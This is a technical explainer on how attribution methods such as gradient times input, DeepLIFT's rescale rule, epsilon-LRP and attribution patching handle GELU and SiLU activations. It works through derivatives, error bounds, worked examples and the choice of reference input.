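# Linearizing GELU and other elementwise activations in neural network attribution

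## What must an attribution method decide at an activation function?

Attribution methods divide a neural network's output among the things that produced it, such as the pixels of an image, the words of a prompt or the network's own internal components. Each receives a score, called its attribution, for how much of the output it accounts for. Researchers use these scores to check what a prediction depends on and, in language models, to find the parts of the network responsible for a particular behaviour. Most of the arithmetic in a network consists of weighted sums, which are easy to divide. Between these sums, however, the network applies a nonlinear activation function to each number separately, and it is not obvious how to divide the result. Several of the best-known methods differ mainly in how they handle this step.

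A single unit shows the difficulty. It multiplies each of its inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$ by a weight, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the result through an activation function $f$:

$$z = \sum_i w_i x_i + b, \qquad y = f(z).$$

The number $z$ is the unit's pre-activation. If the inputs move from some starting values $\bar x_i$ to their actual values $x_i$, the pre-activation moves by

$$z - \bar z = \sum_i w_i (x_i - \bar x_i).$$

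The bias cancels and each input has its own term, so input $i$ accounts for exactly $w_i(x_i-\bar x_i)$ of the change in $z$. The change in $y$ does not divide among the inputs this way, because the amount one input adds to $f(z)$ depends on what the other inputs have already contributed to $z$.

### The activation functions

Five functions matter here. In the table, $\Phi(z)$ is the normal distribution function, the probability that a standard normal random variable falls below $z$.

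| Function | Formula | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | $\max(0, z)$ | zero for negative $z$, then a straight line of slope 1 |
| tanh | $\dfrac{e^z - e^{-z}}{e^z + e^{-z}}$ | S-curve from −1 to 1, passing through zero |
| sigmoid, $\sigma(z)$ | $\dfrac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$ | S-curve from 0 to 1, with value 0.5 at $z=0$ |
| GELU | $z\,\Phi(z)$ | close to zero far to the left, a shallow dip below zero, then close to $z$ |
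| SiLU | $z\,\sigma(z)$ | like GELU, with a deeper and wider dip |

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*, derived GELU from a random switch. A unit passes on its pre-activation $z$ unchanged with probability $\Phi(z)$ and otherwise outputs zero, so its average output is $z\,\Phi(z)$. ReLU has the same form, with a switch that is always on for positive $z$ and always off for negative $z$. *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations* (2026) writes ReLU, GELU and SiLU as $z$ times a gate that lies between 0 and 1 and never decreases as $z$ grows. The gate is $\Phi(z)$ for GELU and $\sigma(z)$ for SiLU, and both equal one half at $z=0$.

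The gates in GELU and SiLU change smoothly, whereas ReLU's jumps, and this affects the curve in two ways. First, GELU has no straight segments, even for positive $z$, so its slope varies with $z$. Second, the curve dips to a minimum below zero. *GELU Activation Function in Deep Learning* (Lee, 2023) puts GELU's minimum at about −0.17, near $z=-0.75$, and *Sigmoid-Weighted Linear Units for Neural Network Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning* (Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya, 2017) puts SiLU's at about −0.28, near $z=-1.28$. To the left of the minimum, increasing the pre-activation lowers the output.

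Software sometimes computes GELU by an approximation built from tanh,

$$0.5\,z\left(1+\tanh\!\left[\sqrt{2/\pi}\,\left(z+0.044715\,z^3\right)\right]\right),$$

which is also the formula that Lee uses. The discrepancy is tiny. The documentation of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, lists −0.1587 for the exact function at $z=-1$ and −0.1588 for the approximation.

Suppose a GELU unit has two inputs, each with weight 1, and a bias of −1. When both inputs are 0, the pre-activation $z$ is −1 and the output is −0.159. When both are 1, $z$ is 1 and the output is 0.841, an increase of exactly 1. If the inputs are switched on one at a time, the first moves $z$ from −1 to 0 and adds 0.159, and the second moves it from 0 to 1 and adds 0.841. The second input appears to matter about five times as much as the first, although their roles are identical, and reversing the order reverses the result.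 Symmetry makes it sensible to credit each input with half the increase here, but when the inputs are unequal, a method needs another rule for dividing it.

### Reference and completeness

The example compared the unit with a state in which both inputs were zero. Such a comparison point is called a reference, or baseline. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define an attribution of a prediction at input $x$, relative to a baseline input $\bar x$, as a list of numbers in which the $i$-th is the contribution of $x_i$ to the prediction. They include a baseline because people who assign blame to a cause implicitly compare what happened with what would have happened without it, and a network needs an input that represents the cause's absence. They suggest a black image for object recognition networks and, for text, an embedding vector (the list of numbers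 that represents a word) of zeros.

The choice of reference input is not always so obvious. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017), which presents DeepLIFT, applies the method to DNA sequences as well as images. An all-zero input does not represent any DNA sequence, so the paper uses as the reference either the expected background frequencies of the four bases or many shuffled copies of the original sequence, averaging the results over the copies. Running the network once on a chosen reference input gives a reference value for every unit, including the $\bar z$ of each activation function.

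With a reference in place it is possible to say what a full account of an output would be. Write $S(x)$ for the output under study and $R_i$ for the attribution of input $i$. A method has the property of completeness if

$$\sum_i R_i = S(x) - S(\bar x),$$

that is, if the scores add up to the whole difference between the actual output and the reference output. Shrikumar and colleagues call the same property summation-to-delta. Sundararajan and colleagues describe it as a sanity check, and one that matters most when somebody uses the output as a quantity, as with a model that estimates insurance premiums, where a user may want every unit of the premium traced to something. Completeness does not pick out a method, however. In the two-input example, 0.159 and 0.841 add up to 1 in either order, and so do one half and one half.

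### One chain rule with a replaceable slope

The ordinary gradient of a network comes from the chain rule of calculus. From a unit $i$ to a unit $j$ in the next layer, the derivative is $w_{ji} f'(z_j)$, the connecting weight times the slope of the activation function at the current pre-activation. Along a longer route through the network these factors multiply, and the derivative of the output with respect to an input is the sum over all routes. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, made one change to this. They kept every weight as it was and replaced $f'(z)$ by a slope $g(z)$ of the user's choosing:

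$$\frac{\partial^g S}{\partial x_i} = \sum_{p}\ \Big(\prod w_p \prod g(z)_p\Big),$$

where $p$ runs over the routes from input $i$ to the output, and the two products collect the weights and the chosen slopes along each route. Multiplying the result by the input, or by the input's distance from its reference value, gives the attribution.

In this notation, methods with very different descriptions are the same calculation with different slopes. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), for instance, is usually described without derivatives. It starts from the output and divides it backwards, layer by layer, in proportion to each input's part in the weighted sum. Ancona and colleagues proved that its common version, ε-LRP, which adds a small constant to avoid division by zero, amounts to setting $g(z)=f(z)/z$. They proved a matching result for DeepLIFT's rescale rule. The table applies each slope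 to the two-input GELU unit, where the true change in output is 1.

| Method | Slope $g$ at an activation function | Value in the example | Sum of the two scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | tangent slope, $f'(z)$ | 1.083 | 2.167 |
| DeepLIFT, rescale rule | secant slope, $\dfrac{f(z)-f(\bar z)}{z-\bar z}$ | 0.500 | 1.000 |
| ε-LRP | $\dfrac{f(z)}{z}$ | 0.841 | 1.683 |

Each row replaces the curve with a straight line. The tangent slope is the slope of the line that touches the curve at the actual pre-activation. In this example, the curve between −1 and 1 is steepest at that point, which causes the overshoot. The secant slope is the slope of the line through the reference point and the actual point. The third line runs from the origin to the actual point, regardless of the reference. The scores for this third row add up to 1.683 because this form of ε-LRP also assigns a share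 to the bias, here −0.841. Adding that share gives the unit's output of 0.841.

Integrated gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, has no row because it doesn't fix a slope for any individual unit. It moves the input along a straight line from the reference to its actual value, computes the ordinary gradient of the whole network at points along the way, and multiplies the average gradient by the change in the input. For a single unit, the average equals the secant slope, which is 0.5 in the example, but with several layers the two can differ.

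How much the choice of slope affects the attribution depends on the activation function. In a fully linear model, all the methods agree. For ReLU, the derivative $f'(z)$ equals the ratio $f(z)/z$ wherever both exist, so ε-LRP and gradient times input give identical scores in a network that uses only ReLUs, as Ancona and colleagues note. This equality does not hold for GELU, whose derivative at $z=1$ is 1.083 while the ratio is 0.841.

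The modified chain rule covers only networks built from weighted sums, activation functions and pooling, which leaves out units that multiply two activations together. Ancona and colleagues give the example $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-1)\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$, on which DeepLIFT, applied in this form, loses completeness. Attention layers in language models also multiply activations together, so they need their own rules, whatever slope a researcher chooses for GELU.

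### A small nudge and a whole change

Someone who looks at these slopes and wants to know which is correct has to say first what the attribution is for. Ancona and colleagues separate local attribution, which describes how the output responds to a tiny change around the actual input, from global attribution, which describes the effect of a feature measured against a reference. They illustrate the difference with a model that predicts a person's capital in ten years from two investments:

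$$C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2.$$

The local attributions are the coefficients, 1.05 and 10. They are the right numbers for deciding where to put the next dollar, and they strongly favor the second investment. But if the person has put $100,000 into the first investment and $1,000 into the second, the first accounts for $105,000 of the $115,000 total and the second for $10,000 (the paper mistakenly prints 1,000 for the second, which doesn't match the total). The first investment now ranks higher, though both rankings are correct.

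In this model both purposes use the same slopes, and the only difference is that one multiplies them by the amount invested. With a nonlinear function the two purposes can need different slopes, as a one-input network from Sundararajan and colleagues shows, $F(x) = 1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$. Its output rises with $x$ until $x=1$ and is flat after that. Between a reference of 0 and an input of 2, the output goes from 0 to 1, and the single input must account for all of that change. The gradient at $x=2$ is zero, which is correct for small changes, since moving $x$ slightly away from 2 doesn't change the output. But multiplying that gradient by the input gives an attribution of zero, which is wrong for the whole change. The secant slope between 0 and 2 is 1/2, and multiplying it by the input gives the correct attribution of 1.

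This makes gradient times input a slightly awkward hybrid of global and local methods. Ancona and colleagues class it as global because it multiplies by the input, but it measures the slope at a single point. Multiplying that slope by the input makes sense only if the curve is close to straight over the whole distance from the reference.

### Why the slope matters for finding circuits

Research on language models routinely uses the same hybrid. A circuit is a set of internal components that together produce a particular behaviour. The standard test of whether a component belongs to a circuit is activation patching, which replaces the component's activation with its value from a run on a different prompt and measures how the output changes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains the method with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre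 is in". The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt while replacing, for example, one layer's output with the saved version. If this makes "Paris" more likely and "Rome" less likely, that layer's output carries information about which landmark the sentence names. The prompts are otherwise alike, so the test does not pick up components that merely register that the text is in English.

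Patching measures the effect of a single replacement exactly, but the result can still mislead researchers about the circuit. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a component that responds only when two earlier components are both in their original state. If both are corrupted, restoring either one alone has no effect, so a researcher who tried only single restorations would miss them.

The obstacle is cost. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) puts it at a number of runs proportional to $nk$ for $n$ prompts and $k$ components. A hundred prompts and ten thousand neurons would take a million runs. Attribution patching estimates all the effects for a pair of prompts at once, and *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) counts two forward passes and one backward pass for the job. In the notation of Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution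 Patching Lies*, where $a$ is a component's activation, $\delta$ the change that the patch would make to it and $M$ the output measure, the exact effect and its estimate are

$$\Delta = M(a+\delta)-M(a), \qquad \hat\Delta = \nabla_a M\cdot\delta .$$

The estimate multiplies a local slope by the whole change $\delta$. It is accurate if $M$ is nearly linear between $a$ and $a+\delta$, but *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) observes that it misses the curvature over a patch of finite size. Much of that curvature can arise in layers after the patched component. The backward pass that computes $\nabla_a M$ runs through all of these layers and multiplies by the tangent slope at each GELU or SiLU. Zhang and Wang found that the downstream nonlinearities, which also include attention and normalization, cause most of the error, and that the curvature at the patched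 unit predicts that error poorly.

A researcher who wants to keep the single backward pass can therefore try changing the slopes it uses. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, 2025) does this with relevance patching, which replaces the gradient with the coefficients of layer-wise relevance propagation and needs no more passes than attribution patching.

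## What does the local gradient say about a GELU unit?

Gradient times input and attribution patching both pass credit back through a GELU unit by multiplying it by GELU's derivative at the unit's pre-activation. Unlike ReLU's derivative, which is either 0 or 1, GELU's can be larger than 1 and is negative for some pre-activations.

### The derivative

GELU multiplies $z$ by the gate $\Phi(z)$. The derivative of $\Phi$ is the normal density, $\varphi(z)=e^{-z^2/2}/\sqrt{2\pi}$, so the product rule gives

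$$f'(z)=\Phi(z)+z\,\varphi(z).$$

Increasing $z$ sends a larger number through the gate, which accounts for the term $\Phi(z)$, and opens the gate slightly wider, which accounts for $z\,\varphi(z)$. The second term is negative when $z$ is negative, because a wider gate lets more of a negative number through.

GELU's slopes at $z$ and $-z$ add to 1. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review of how strongly networks can amplify a change in their input, uses this symmetry to find the extremes of the slope. The maximum is about 1.129, at $z=\sqrt2\approx1.41$, and the minimum is therefore about −0.129, at $z=-\sqrt2$.

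| $z$ | Output $f(z)$ | Tangent slope $f'(z)$ | Ratio $f(z)/z$ | $z f'(z)-f(z)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −0.004 | −0.012 | 0.001 | 0.040 |
| −1 | −0.159 | −0.083 | 0.159 | 0.242 |
| −0.75 | −0.170 | 0.001 | 0.227 | 0.169 |
| 1 | 0.841 | 1.083 | 0.841 | 0.242 |
| 1.41 | 1.303 | 1.129 | 0.921 | 0.294 |
| 3 | 2.996 | 1.012 | 0.999 | 0.040 |

The ratio $f(z)/z$ is the gate, $\Phi(z)$, so it always lies between 0 and 1. The tangent slope is above 1 for every $z$ greater than about 0.75, although the excess is only about 1% by $z=3$. At $z=1.41$, the gradient multiplies the credit passed back through the unit by 1.129, while the gate is only 0.92. Slopes multiply along a route through the network, so the excess can build up. In an extreme case, a route through twelve GELU units all at $z=1.41$ would multiply the credit by about 4.3 with the tangent slopes and about 0.37 with the gates.

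At GELU's minimum, near $z=-0.75$, the slope is zero but the output is −0.17. A unit there contributes to the next layer, but the gradient passes none of that contribution back to the unit's inputs. This doesn't happen with ReLU, because its slope and output are both zero for negative $z$.

GELU's slope is negative for pre-activations below −0.75. If a unit has no bias and a single input that contributes −1 to the pre-activation, removing that input would raise the output from −0.159 to 0, so the input's effect is −0.159. Gradient times input assigns it $-1\times-0.083=+0.083$, which has the wrong sign. This happens because the derivative is accurate only for small changes, and removing the input moves the pre-activation from −1 to 0.

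Hendrycks and Gimpel chose the normal distribution for GELU's gate because the inputs to neurons tend to follow one, especially in networks that normalize their activations. If pre-activations were exactly standard normal, about 23% would fall where the slope is negative and another 23% where it is above 1. Trained language models need not follow that distribution, so these figures only indicate that neither case is rare.

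### The error at a single unit

The last column of the table measures how far gradient times input misses completeness. Take the reference pre-activation to be zero, where GELU's output is also zero, and count the bias as one more input. The shares of all the inputs then add up to $z f'(z)$, whereas they should add up to $f(z)$. The difference is

$$z f'(z)-f(z)=z\Phi(z)+z^2\varphi(z)-z\Phi(z)=z^2\varphi(z).$$

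The error, $z f'(z)-f(z)$, is zero at $z=0$ and positive everywhere else, so the total is too high except at $z=0$. The error is largest at $z=\pm1.41$, where it reaches about 0.29, and it approaches zero far out in both tails. The slope has its extremes at the same two points because the derivative of the error is $z f''(z)$, which away from $z=0$ is zero only where $f''(z)=0$.

The formula also explains part of the overshoot in the earlier example, where the unit has two inputs of 1 and a bias of −1. Gradient times input assigned the two inputs a total of 2.167. Including the bias's share of −1.083 lowers the total to 1.083, which still exceeds the output of 0.841 by $\varphi(1)=0.242$.

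Whether an error of 0.29 is small depends on the size of the output. Gradient times input is 1.3% too high at $z=3$ and 29% too high at $z=1$. At $z=-3$ the output is −0.004, but gradient times input is +0.036, almost nine times as large and of the opposite sign. For standard normal pre-activations, the average output is $1/(2\sqrt\pi)\approx0.28$ and the average error is exactly half that, so gradient times input would overstate the average output by 50%.

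These errors may not show up in the total for a whole network. In a network with one hidden layer, the output is a weighted sum of GELU units, so each unit's error is multiplied by its outgoing weight. Some weights are positive and others negative, so the errors can cancel. A researcher who checks only that the attributions add up to roughly the right total could therefore miss large errors at individual units.

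### SiLU and ReLU

The same steps work for SiLU, with the sigmoid $\sigma(z)$ in place of $\Phi(z)$:

$$f'(z)=\sigma(z)+z\,\sigma(z)\big(1-\sigma(z)\big),\qquad z f'(z)-f(z)=z^2\sigma(z)\big(1-\sigma(z)\big).$$

SiLU's error peaks at about 0.44, near $z=\pm2.4$. Its slope reaches its extremes at the same two points, and *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* gives the maximum as 1.0998. SiLU's slope goes less far outside the range from 0 to 1 than GELU's, but its largest error is about 50% larger, because the error is the gap in slope multiplied by the distance from zero, and SiLU bends over a longer distance. Hendrycks and Gimpel approximate GELU as $z\,\sigma(1.702z)$, so SiLU is roughly GELU stretched by a factor of 1.7 in both directions. This predicts a peak near $z=2.4$, which is right, and a peak error of 0.50, which is somewhat too high.

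For ReLU the error is zero when the reference pre-activation is zero, since $f'(z)$ equals $f(z)/z$. With other references it can be nonzero. If a ReLU unit's pre-activation moves from −1 to 1, the predicted change using the tangent slope at 1 is 2, but the output changes by only 1. The kink at zero causes this error, as curvature does in GELU.

### Small changes

A different choice of reference changes the size of the error, but for small changes there is a simple limit on it. If a unit's pre-activation moves from $z$ to $z+\delta$, Taylor's theorem gives

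$$f(z+\delta)-f(z)=f'(z)\,\delta+\tfrac12 f''(\xi)\,\delta^2$$

for some $\xi$ between the two points. The tangent supplies the term $f'(z)\,\delta$ and the last term is the error. Li, Ma and Wu (2020), in *Complexity Measures for Neural Networks with General Activation Functions Using Path-based Norms*, work out the second derivative of GELU,

$$f''(z)=\varphi(z)\,(2-z^2),$$

which changes sign at $z=\pm1.41$. Its peak is at zero, where Omae, Sakai and colleagues (2026), in *Wolkowicz-Styan Upper Bound on the Hessian Eigenspectrum for Cross-Entropy Loss*, give its value as $\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx0.80$. It never falls below about −0.11. Half of 0.80 is 0.40, so

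$$\big|f(z+\delta)-f(z)-f'(z)\,\delta\big|\le 0.4\,\delta^2.$$

For SiLU the second derivative peaks at 0.5, also at zero, which gives a limit of $0.25\,\delta^2$.

The tangent's error comes close to its quadratic limit when the change starts from zero. Moving $z$ from 0 to 0.1 raises the output by 0.054, while the tangent predicts 0.050. Moving it from 0 to 0.5 raises the output by 0.346, while the tangent predicts 0.250. For a move from 0 to 1, the actual increase is 0.841 and the predicted increase is 0.500. The limit is too loose to be useful for changes much larger than 1.

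It also limits only the absolute error. At $z=-0.75$, increasing $z$ by 0.1 raises the output by about 0.0024, but the tangent predicts less than 0.0001, so it misses nearly all of a tiny change. This error is harmless if other units contribute much more to the output, but it could matter if many units are near their minimum and all move in the same direction.

The tangent is the right tool for what Ancona and colleagues call local attribution, because its slope is exactly the quantity sought. It also approximates larger changes well where the curve is almost straight. For example, GELU's output rises by 1.004 from $z=3$ to $z=4$, and the tangent at 3 predicts 1.012.

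### What complete methods add to the gradient

A result about smooth models in general puts the single-unit error in a wider setting. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, consider any attribution method with three properties. It is complete with respect to a reference $\bar x$. It gives zero to an input that never affects the output. And it is linear, which means that the attributions for a sum of two models are the sums of the attributions for each. Integrated gradients is such a method. They prove that, for a twice-differentiable model $F$ and any point $x_0$, the attribution of input $i$ must have the form

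$$R_i(F)=\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}(x_0)\,(x_i-\bar x_i)+R_i(\text{remainder}),$$

where the remainder is the difference between $F$ and its linear approximation at $x_0$.

The proof splits the model into its linear approximation and a remainder. The linear approximation is a constant plus one term for each input. Because each term depends on only one input, the other inputs must receive zero attribution for it, and completeness then assigns the term's whole change to that one input. This attribution is the gradient multiplied by the change in the input. By linearity, each input's total attribution is this product plus its attribution from the remainder.

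For a single GELU unit with the pre-activation as its only input, a reference of zero, and $x_0$ at the actual value, the remainder's attribution is $-z^2\varphi(z)$, which exactly corrects the overshoot. With several inputs, completeness fixes only the total correction, not how it is divided among the inputs, so complete methods with the same gradient term can still differ in the attribution they give to every input.

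Taimeskhanov and Garreau also bound the size of the correction. If every input lies between 0 and 1, and the attributions change by at most $L$ times the largest change in the model's output, the correction is no larger than $\tfrac12 L d M$, where $d$ is the number of inputs and $M$ is the model's greatest curvature anywhere in its domain. They take this as a sign that the usual requirements on attributions are too restrictive, because those requirements force every method to resemble gradient times input when the model is nearly linear. That conclusion is fair for a model with little curvature, but in a large language model the bound allows corrections far larger than the gradient term, because $d$ runs to thousands and $M$ is a worst case over all inputs. They extend the argument to ReLU networks by smoothing out the kinks, but as the smoothing shrinks, the curvature at a kink grows without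 limit, and so does the bound.

### Attribution patching

Attribution patching applies the same linearization to two runs of a model, one that supplies the patch and one that receives it. With the two runs marked, the estimate for a component's activation $A$ and an output measure $M$ is

$$\hat\Delta_A=\big(A_{\text{supplying}}-A_{\text{receiving}}\big)\cdot\left.\frac{\partial M}{\partial A}\right|_{\text{receiving run}}.$$

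Attribution patching takes the gradient on the run that receives the patch, because that is the run whose behaviour the patch would change. Nanda's *Attribution Patching*, the post that introduced the method, uses the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", where the answer is "Mary". In the corrupted prompt, Mary gives the bag, so the answer is "John". Nanda copies activations from the original run into the corrupted run and therefore takes the gradient on the corrupted prompt. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) patches in the opposite direction and takes the gradient on the original prompt.

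For the same pair of prompts, the error in the estimate can depend heavily on the direction of patching. Suppose that patching an earlier component moves the pre-activation $z$ of a later GELU unit between −1 and 1. If the receiving run has $z=-1$, the tangent slope is −0.083 and the estimated change in the unit's output is −0.167, which has the wrong sign because the true change is +1. If the receiving run has $z=1$, the slope is 1.083 and the estimated change is −2.167, more than twice the true change of −1.

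If the component is a GELU unit and the patch replaces its output, the patch fixes the change in output exactly. The gradient then includes only the slopes of later units, not the unit's own slope.

Linear estimates are fast to compute, and they can also be added together. The estimate for a layer of neurons is the sum of the estimates for its neurons, and the estimate for a head (one of the parallel units of an attention layer) is the sum of its estimates over positions in the prompt. True patching effects may not add up this way.

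### Why the approximation fails

Nanda's case for the method assumes that a patch is a small, local change. The post gives several reasons why it may not be, and the most relevant to GELU is that a unit may be saturated in the receiving run. In GELU's negative tail the slope is close to zero, so if the patch would move a unit out of the tail, its output can change a lot even though the estimate is near zero. Attention weights near 0 or 1 cause the same problem. When a unit moves into a saturated region instead, the estimate is too large. Nanda is less concerned about this error because researchers can recheck the highest-scoring components with real patching, but they are unlikely to recheck one that scored near zero. Outside the tail, GELU's slope is also zero at its minimum, at an input near −0.75, so the estimate can miss a large change there too.

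Another reason the post gives is that features interact. Nanda points out that real patching of one activation at a time also misses interactions, so the linear approximation doesn't cause that problem. It does cause the gradient's error under saturation, where real patching gives the right answer.

Layer normalization, which rescales a vector of activations to a standard size, can make the gradient approximation inaccurate for large patches. If a patch changes the vector only along the vector's own direction, rescaling cancels the change and the gradient is zero. A patch at right angles to the vector passes through almost as if the operation were linear. The output of one attention head is usually a small part of the vector and nearly at right angles to the rest. Replacing the entire residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, is a much larger change, and Nanda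 found that the approximation worked poorly for it on GPT-2 Small. Nanda's post suggests treating the scaling factor as a constant in the backward pass as one remedy.

Nanda also expected poor results for circuits that depend heavily on MLP layers, which contain the GELU units, particularly where a few units matter a lot and are more likely to be saturated. He calls this a guess based on limited evidence.

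Kramár and colleagues also show how a small error in slope can cause a large error in a component's estimated effect. A component can affect the output directly and through later layers, and the two effects may nearly cancel. If the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, the total is 0.10. If an estimate gets the direct effect right but overstates the indirect one by 10%, the indirect effect becomes −0.99 and the total falls to 0.01. GELU's slope is often wrong by more than 10%, so the estimate can easily miss a component with a real effect. To disrupt the cancellation, they block the gradient through one layer at a time and average the sizes of the resulting estimates, which requires one backward pass per layer. Of the three worst misses that this corrected, two had direct effects more than five times as large as their total effects, as cancellation would predict. The third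 had no direct effect, so its error must have arisen some other way, perhaps from cancellation between indirect routes.

For saturated attention, they compute how much the patch actually changes the attention weights instead of estimating the change with a tangent. They then multiply this change by the gradient of the output with respect to those weights. Doing this for all the attention components takes less computation in total than two extra forward passes, and it removed many of the false near-zero scores in their tests on Pythia-12B, a language model with 12 billion parameters.

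## How does DeepLIFT's rescale rule replace the gradient?

DeepLIFT's rescale rule (Shrikumar et al.) replaces the gradient, or tangent slope, with the secant slope between the reference and actual pre-activations. Over large changes, the tangent slope can be badly wrong and can even have the wrong sign.

### Multipliers and the backward pass

Write $\Delta$ for the difference between a quantity's actual and reference values, so that $\Delta z=z-\bar z$. If $C_{x\to t}$ is the part of $\Delta t$ that the method credits to $\Delta x$, the multiplier is

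$$m_{x\to t}=\frac{C_{x\to t}}{\Delta x}.$$

A derivative is the change in output per unit of input for a vanishingly small change. A multiplier is the same ratio for the whole change from the reference. DeepLIFT computes its attributions in six steps:

1. Run the network on the reference input and record each unit's pre-activation $\bar z$ and output $\bar y$.
2. Run it on the actual input and record $z$ and $y$.
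3. At each weighted sum, use the weight $w_i$ as the multiplier of input $i$. This is the linear rule, and it is exact because $\Delta z=\sum_i w_i\,\Delta x_i$.
4. At each activation function, use $\Delta y/\Delta z$. This is the rescale rule.
5. Work backwards from the output $t$, combining the multipliers of successive layers by the chain rule below.
6. Multiply each input's multiplier by $\Delta x_i$.

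For inputs $x_i$, a layer of units $y_j$ and an output $t$, the chain rule for multipliers is

$$m_{x_i\to t}=\sum_j m_{x_i\to y_j}\,m_{y_j\to t}.$$

DeepLIFT's rule for combining multipliers across layers has the same form as the chain rule for derivatives, so a single backward pass is enough to compute them. The only extra computation compared with an ordinary gradient is the forward pass on the reference.

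A network of three GELU units shows the calculation. Units A and B both read the inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$, and C reads A and B:

$$z_A=x_1+0.5\,x_2+0.5,\qquad z_B=x_1+x_2-1,\qquad z_C=y_A-y_B.$$

The reference input is $(0,0)$ and the actual input is $(1,1)$.

| Unit | Pre-activation, reference to actual | Output, reference to actual | Rescale multiplier | Tangent slope at the actual input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
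| A | 0.5 to 2 | 0.3457 to 1.9545 | 1.0725 | 1.0852 |
| B | −1 to 1 | −0.1587 to 0.8413 | 0.5000 | 1.0833 |
| C | 0.5044 to 1.1132 | 0.3495 to 0.9653 | 1.0115 | 1.1062 |

Input $x_1$ feeds A and B with weight 1 each, and C subtracts B, so the multiplier for $x_1$ is $1.0115\times(1.0725-0.5)=0.5791$. The weight from $x_2$ into A is only 0.5, so its multiplier is $1.0115\times(0.5363-0.5)=0.0367$. Both inputs changed by 1, so each attribution equals its multiplier. The attributions sum to 0.6158, equal to the rise in C's output.

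With the tangent slopes, $x_1$ gets an attribution of 0.002 and $x_2$ gets −0.598. These sum to −0.596, although the output rose by 0.616. Most of the error comes from B, whose tangent slope is more than twice its secant slope.

### Why completeness survives the chaining

The exact total is no accident. Suppose that completeness holds at each step separately, so that the inputs' contributions to each $y_j$ add up to $\Delta y_j$, and the contributions of the $y_j$ to $t$ add up to $\Delta t$. Then

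$$\sum_i m_{x_i\to t}\,\Delta x_i=\sum_j m_{y_j\to t}\sum_i m_{x_i\to y_j}\,\Delta x_i=\sum_j m_{y_j\to t}\,\Delta y_j=\Delta t.$$

The first equality substitutes the chain rule and changes the order of the sums. The second uses completeness between the inputs and the layer, and the third uses it between the layer and the output. Repeating the argument one layer at a time extends the result to networks of any depth.

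The proof requires the $y_j$ to include everything through which the inputs affect $t$. If a network also carries a value past the layer, as the residual stream of a language model does, that value must count as another $y_j$, with its own multiplier. The proof also requires completeness at every step, because one operation with the wrong multiplier makes the total wrong unless another error cancels it.

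### The slope is forced once the reference is fixed

An activation function has only one input, its pre-activation. Completeness therefore requires the whole of $\Delta y$ to go to $\Delta z$, and the multiplier can only be $\Delta y/\Delta z$. Any method that passes credit back one function at a time, and is complete at each of them, must use the secant slope at GELU, and its only remaining freedom is the reference. (DeepLIFT's alternative rule for cancelling inputs, RevealCancel, gets around this by splitting $\Delta z$ into a positive and a negative part first.)

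Unit A in the example moves from $z=0.5$ to $z=2$, and its output rises by 1.609, so the secant slope is $1.609/1.5=1.073$. The tangent at 0.5 has slope 0.867, which gives a predicted rise of 1.301, 19% too low. The tangent at 2 has slope 1.085, which gives 1.628, 1% too high.

Here the secant slope lies between the two tangent slopes, but that isn't always the case. From $z=1$ to $z=2$, the secant slope is 1.113, while the tangent slopes at the two ends are 1.083 and 1.085, because GELU is steepest in between. By the mean value theorem, the secant slope always equals GELU's derivative somewhere between the two points, so the rescale multiplier of a GELU unit stays within the derivative's range, from −0.129 to 1.129.

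The secant slope also stays the same when the reference and the actual input are swapped, so every multiplier is unchanged and every attribution changes sign. The tangent slope lacks this symmetry, which is why the direction of patching matters so much for attribution patching.

As $z$ approaches $\bar z$, the secant slope approaches the derivative, but computing it means dividing one tiny number by another. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore switch to the derivative when the two are close. By the error bound worked out for the tangent, using the derivative over a distance $\delta$ misstates a GELU unit's change in output by at most $0.4\,\delta^2$, which is less than $10^{-12}$ when $\delta$ is one millionth.

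### Choosing the reference

The choice of reference can matter more than the choice between tangent and secant. In the table, a GELU unit's actual pre-activation is fixed at 2 and only the reference varies.

| Reference pre-activation | Change in output | Secant slope |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 1.959 | 0.392 |
| −1 | 2.113 | 0.704 |
| 0 | 1.954 | 0.977 |
| 0.5 | 1.609 | 1.073 |
| 1 | 1.113 | 1.113 |
| 1.9 | 0.109 | 1.091 |

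Even the sign of the secant slope can depend on the reference. For a GELU unit at $z=-1$, the slope is 0.159 with a reference of 0 and −0.077 with a reference of −3, because GELU decreases between −3 and −1.

Shrikumar and colleagues suggest asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digit images, they use an all-zero image because that is the background of the digits. In activation patching, the second prompt already provides the comparison.

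An input that equals its reference value always gets an attribution of zero, however much the network relies on it. *Tutorial A3*, from the documentation of the genomics software library tangermeme, shows this with DNA. It places two copies of the same short pattern in a random sequence and uses shuffled versions of the sequence as references. With a single shuffle, several letters inside the second copy get zero because the shuffled sequence happens to have the same letters in those positions. As the number of shuffles rises to 50, the attributions for the two copies become similar, though each added shuffle helps less. The tutorial's author prefers shuffled references but doubts that anybody knows what the best reference is, partly because there is no clear way to evaluate one. Completeness doesn't help in choosing a reference, since DeepLIFT satisfies it for all of them.

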